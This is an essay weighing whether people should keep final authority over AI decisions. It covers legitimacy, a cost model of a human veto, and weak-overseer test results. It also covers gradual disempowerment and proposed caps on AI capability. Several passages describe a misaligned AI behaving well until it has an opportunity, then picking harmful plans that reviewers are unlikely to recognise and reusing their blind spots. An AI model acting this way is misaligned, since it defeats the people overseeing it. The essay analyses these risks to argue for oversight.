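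Amodei's distinction is clear for a cancer drug. An AI can design the drug, while a health service decides which patients get it first. The distinction is less clear when an AI decides who receives a disability benefit, because the AI is completing a task for the agency but governing the applicant. And if an AI forecasts a city's tax revenue, drafts the budget and ranks the possible cuts, those tasks together may leave the council little to decide.

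Some people who expect a handover to AI don't want one. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. He says people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other option once superintelligence exists. Predicting a handover doesn't give anyone a reason to help bring it about.

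### The case for handing over

Supporters of a handover argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide is irrational or even unethical. Their usual example is the self-driving car. Suppose human drivers in a country cause 1,000 deaths a year, and automated cars would cause 200. If people insist on driving, 800 more people die each year, many of them passengers and pedestrians who had no say.

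Human review can also reduce accuracy, since anyone who checks a much more accurate AI is likely to overturn more right answers than wrong ones. Review takes time, too. If an AI detects a fault spreading through a power grid, a ten-minute approval may come too late to prevent a blackout.

In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2025) also considers the cost of people's labour. He imagines an AI that is right 95% of the time at almost no cost, and a person who raises this to 96% by spending half an hour on each decision. He thinks an organisation would rightly choose the AI alone. In 1,000 decisions, the person would spend 500 hours preventing 10 errors, or 50 hours for each. That time is worth spending to prevent a death, but not a misfiled invoice.

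Keeping a person involved doesn't always reduce accuracy. In a 2025 Stanford study that Nielsen describes, doctors who made treatment decisions with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone.

Driving is also an unusually favourable example for handing decisions to AI. Everyone agrees that crashes are bad, they happen often enough to measure, and the passenger still chooses the destination. A good safety record can justify letting an AI steer, but not letting it set a hospital's budget, because people disagree about what a good budget would achieve and may wait years to see its effects.

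### Ends, legitimacy and insurance

Skill helps people reach a goal but doesn't determine which goal they should have. An AI may be able to predict exactly how much closing a rural ward would shorten waiting times in the city. But someone still has to choose whether city patients' time matters more than rural patients' journeys, and that choice is about what the health service is for. Even Nielsen, who wants people out of most of the work, separates judgement about how to do a task from "agency", the decision to do it. He thinks agency still matters most, at least for now.

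An AI might predict what residents would choose after careful thought, perhaps better than their councillors could. This would be useful evidence for the council, but a prediction made before residents have debated the choice can't replace their agreement. People often find out what they want by arguing about it, and they may change their minds when they hear from those who would lose the ward.

The argument about ends doesn't support keeping every critical decision with people. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, propose that people should define the goals of the work and make the critical decisions, however advanced the AI. But some critical decisions depend almost entirely on skill, such as how to adjust a ventilator for a patient who wants to live, and keeping those with people needs a different argument.

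One argument for people keeping the final say is that power needs legitimacy. People have more reason to accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair part in choosing who makes it and can remove that person. On this view, an AI that governed well without people's consent would still lack legitimacy. Amodei compares rule by AI to autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently.

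Democracies already give some decisions to people whom nobody elected. For example, legislators let central bankers set interest rates because they thought the bankers would do it better. But legislators chose the bank's goals and can change the law if the bank performs badly. A public vote could legitimately give an AI similar authority, but only if people remained able to take it back, in practice as well as in law.

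People may also keep a veto in case an AI's aims differ from theirs. A good record is weaker evidence about an AI's aims than about its ability, because an AI with different aims might behave well until it had an opportunity to pursue them. The veto is worth keeping if stopping the AI's worst proposals prevents more harm than the veto causes, even if people are no better than the AI on average.

### What a veto is worth

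Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is seriously harmful, *q* the chance that a person recognises this and blocks it, and *L* the loss avoided. The veto is worth having if

*p* × *q* × *L* > cost of the veto

Suppose an AI sends proposals to the board of a hospital group. One in 1,000 would do €100 million of harm, counting deaths as well as money, so the average proposal carries €100,000 of expected harm. The board spends €5,000 reviewing each one. It also wrongly rejects 1% of the good proposals, each worth €1 million, which costs another €10,000 per proposal on average. The veto therefore costs about €15,000 per proposal, and is justified only if the board rejects at least 15% of the harmful ones.

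The next table shows what happens as the AI pulls ahead, assuming that *q* falls the way a weaker player's expected score does in chess.

| AI's lead in rating points | Chance of recognising harm (*q*) | Expected loss avoided per proposal | After subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | €50,000 | +€35,000 |
| 200 | 24% | €24,000 | +€9,000 |
| 400 | 9% | €9,000 | −€6,000 |
| 800 | 1% | €1,000 | −€14,000 |

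With these figures, the veto is no longer worth its cost once the lead reaches about 300 points. But the chess curve is only an assumption, and the method of oversight can matter as much as the gap. When Engels and colleagues tested weaker AI models as overseers at a gap of 400 points, the overseers succeeded in about 52% of debates but in less than 14% of the other games. This board's veto would be worth more than three times its cost at a 52% success rate, but would lose a little money at 14%.

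The size of the possible loss also matters. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and would cost €10 billion. A board that recognised and vetoed only 1% of harmful proposals would avoid an expected loss of €100,000 per proposal reviewed. This is a reason to keep a veto over decisions that could be catastrophic or irreversible, and to drop it for routine ones.

Catching one harmful proposal could also reveal that something is wrong with the AI. If an AI with different aims made 20 harmful proposals and the board had a 9% chance of recognising each, the board would have an 85% chance of catching at least one. It could then switch the AI off and investigate. But it would probably have approved several others by then, and the catch would come too late if the first had already caused a disaster.

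The calculation is least reliable for the kind of AI that the veto is supposed to guard against. An AI trying to get a harmful plan approved would choose one that the board was unlikely to recognise as harmful, so *q* could be close to zero for such plans even if the board caught most honest mistakes. The 20 chances would not be independent either, since an AI that had found one blind spot could keep using it.

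In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) thinks people could not control a superintelligence at all. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose staff do 100 days' work for each day the executive works. With superintelligence, he adds, the gap in understanding would be so wide that a person in charge would be like a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the rule would have no practical effect.

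He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Roughly, a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system has ways to vary. This is a strong objection to the idea that people could steer everything a superintelligence did. It is a weaker objection to a veto, because a person can switch off a machine without understanding most of it. The person still needs some sign that they should switch it off, and the machine must not prevent it.

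### Authority that exists only on paper

A person can keep the legal right to decide while losing any real influence over the decision. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers to decide faster and better. The executive gets one too, and its advice is good again and again. Checking the advice takes time that competitors don't spend, so the executive checks less and less, until the job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". Jadad's account of drift describes the same change inside an organisation.

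The design of the veto can have this effect from the first day. At the sixth of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, which Gao and colleagues reproduce, the computer gives a person a limited time to object before it acts. If the person has 30 seconds but needs an hour to check the proposed action, the computer will act before they can tell whether to object.

An approver who never refuses may have received only good proposals. To find out, the hospital group could plant some proposals it knows to be harmful and count how many the board stops. The resulting estimate of *q* would probably be too high, because the people who write the test can include only harms they understand.

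A board also needs to be able to replace a plan it rejects, which it can't do if it has dismissed its planners and no longer knows how to run the wards without the AI. Refusing a plan might then do more damage than following a bad one, and everyone involved would know that.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that something similar could happen to whole societies. Castro quotes his worry that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Parliaments could then keep voting on laws whose effects no member understands.

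### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI tried to seize it.

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on.
2. This dependence gives people influence. Workers can strike, taxpayers can demand a say, and officials can refuse an order.
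3. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people's work, each organisation has a reason to replace them. Those that don't may lose to competitors.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, so they may drift towards goals that most people don't share.
5. Losses in one area make the others worse. Companies that employ few people can spend their wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to protect voters.
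6. In the end, people may have too little influence left to reverse the change, even if they still have the right to vote.

Every AI in this story could do exactly what its owner asks, and each replacement could pass a careful cost-benefit test. But the hospital board assesses one proposal at a time, so its calculation leaves out how people's bargaining power changes when thousands of organisations make the same choice.

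Steps 2 and 4 are the most open to doubt. Governments spend heavily on people who produce little, such as young children and the very old, but those people have relatives who work and vote, so this doesn't show what governments would do if almost nobody worked. Oil-funded states are a closer comparison because they don't need to tax their citizens much. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its people, at least if the institutions already exist. However, Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except the oil money, while *Gradual Disempowerment* is about a society that would need them for very little.

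### How quickly institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a related case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

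Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. One, which they say includes many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and tries to fit AI around them. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They want a wide range of defences against AI's risks, with much more attention to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

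Some evidence supports their view of the pace of change. Demirer and colleagues found that AI increased developers' code output far more than their software releases. Similarly, Ball thinks that if believers in the silent consensus had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is.

If change is slow, step 3 of the argument for gradual disempowerment will take longer, and people will have time to notice what they are losing and change the rules. But the result could still be the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that could take decades, and competition could remove the obstacles one at a time. Ball accepts that he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete companies run by people.

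Some of the obstacles also give people influence. A drug trial delays a treatment, but it also lets regulators refuse the treatment and patients decline to take part. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether simulated tests and new regulatory processes could make trials faster. Reformers could easily remove the regulator's power to refuse along with the delay, so they would have to preserve that power while speeding up trials.

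### Not building what people can't control

If a veto becomes worthless once the gap in ability between people and AI is wide enough, people could try to keep the gap small. Mowshowitz says that every plan he knows of, apart from not building superintelligence, either amounts to handing control to AI or is at least as bad.

Aguirre proposes that governments prevent anyone from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at only one task. To enforce the limit, governments would cap the computing power that anyone can use to train or run a system. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the specialised chips. He would also impose strict liability on the developers of the most dangerous systems.

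Aguirre does not want the ban to be permanent in every case. Humanity as a whole might later decide to build more powerful systems, once it knew how to do so safely. Until then, the ban would delay any cures that only such a system could find. A fixed cap on computing power would also restrict less over time, as developers learn to build more capable systems with the same amount. A country that refused to join could gain an advantage, although Aguirre replies that no one wins a race to build a system beyond human control.

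On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a looser limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

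OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies can measure perplexity easily, but it doesn't show whether a person would recognise a harmful proposal. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ greatly in how honestly they explain their plans.

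The company also wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That comes closer to *q*, and tests with planted proposals could help measure it. The statement doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. Without those details, a company under pressure from competitors would be judging its own safeguards.

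### Keeping some activities free of AI

People can keep AI out of some activities even where it would do better, because sometimes the activity loses its purpose without people. A jury's verdict is a judgment by fellow citizens, and an AI's verdict would not be, even if it were more accurate. A friend's advice matters partly because the friend took the trouble to think about the problem.

Doing some things without AI can also protect people's ability to refuse it elsewhere. A town that drills its staff to run an evacuation without AI can switch the AI off and still evacuate people. Citizens who discuss a new law together before they consult an AI have their own views to compare with its advice.

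Choosing to do without AI can harm people who had no part in the choice. A chess club can ban engines without harming anyone, but a hospital that diagnoses without AI to keep its doctors in practice may miss cancers in patients who never agreed to the risk.
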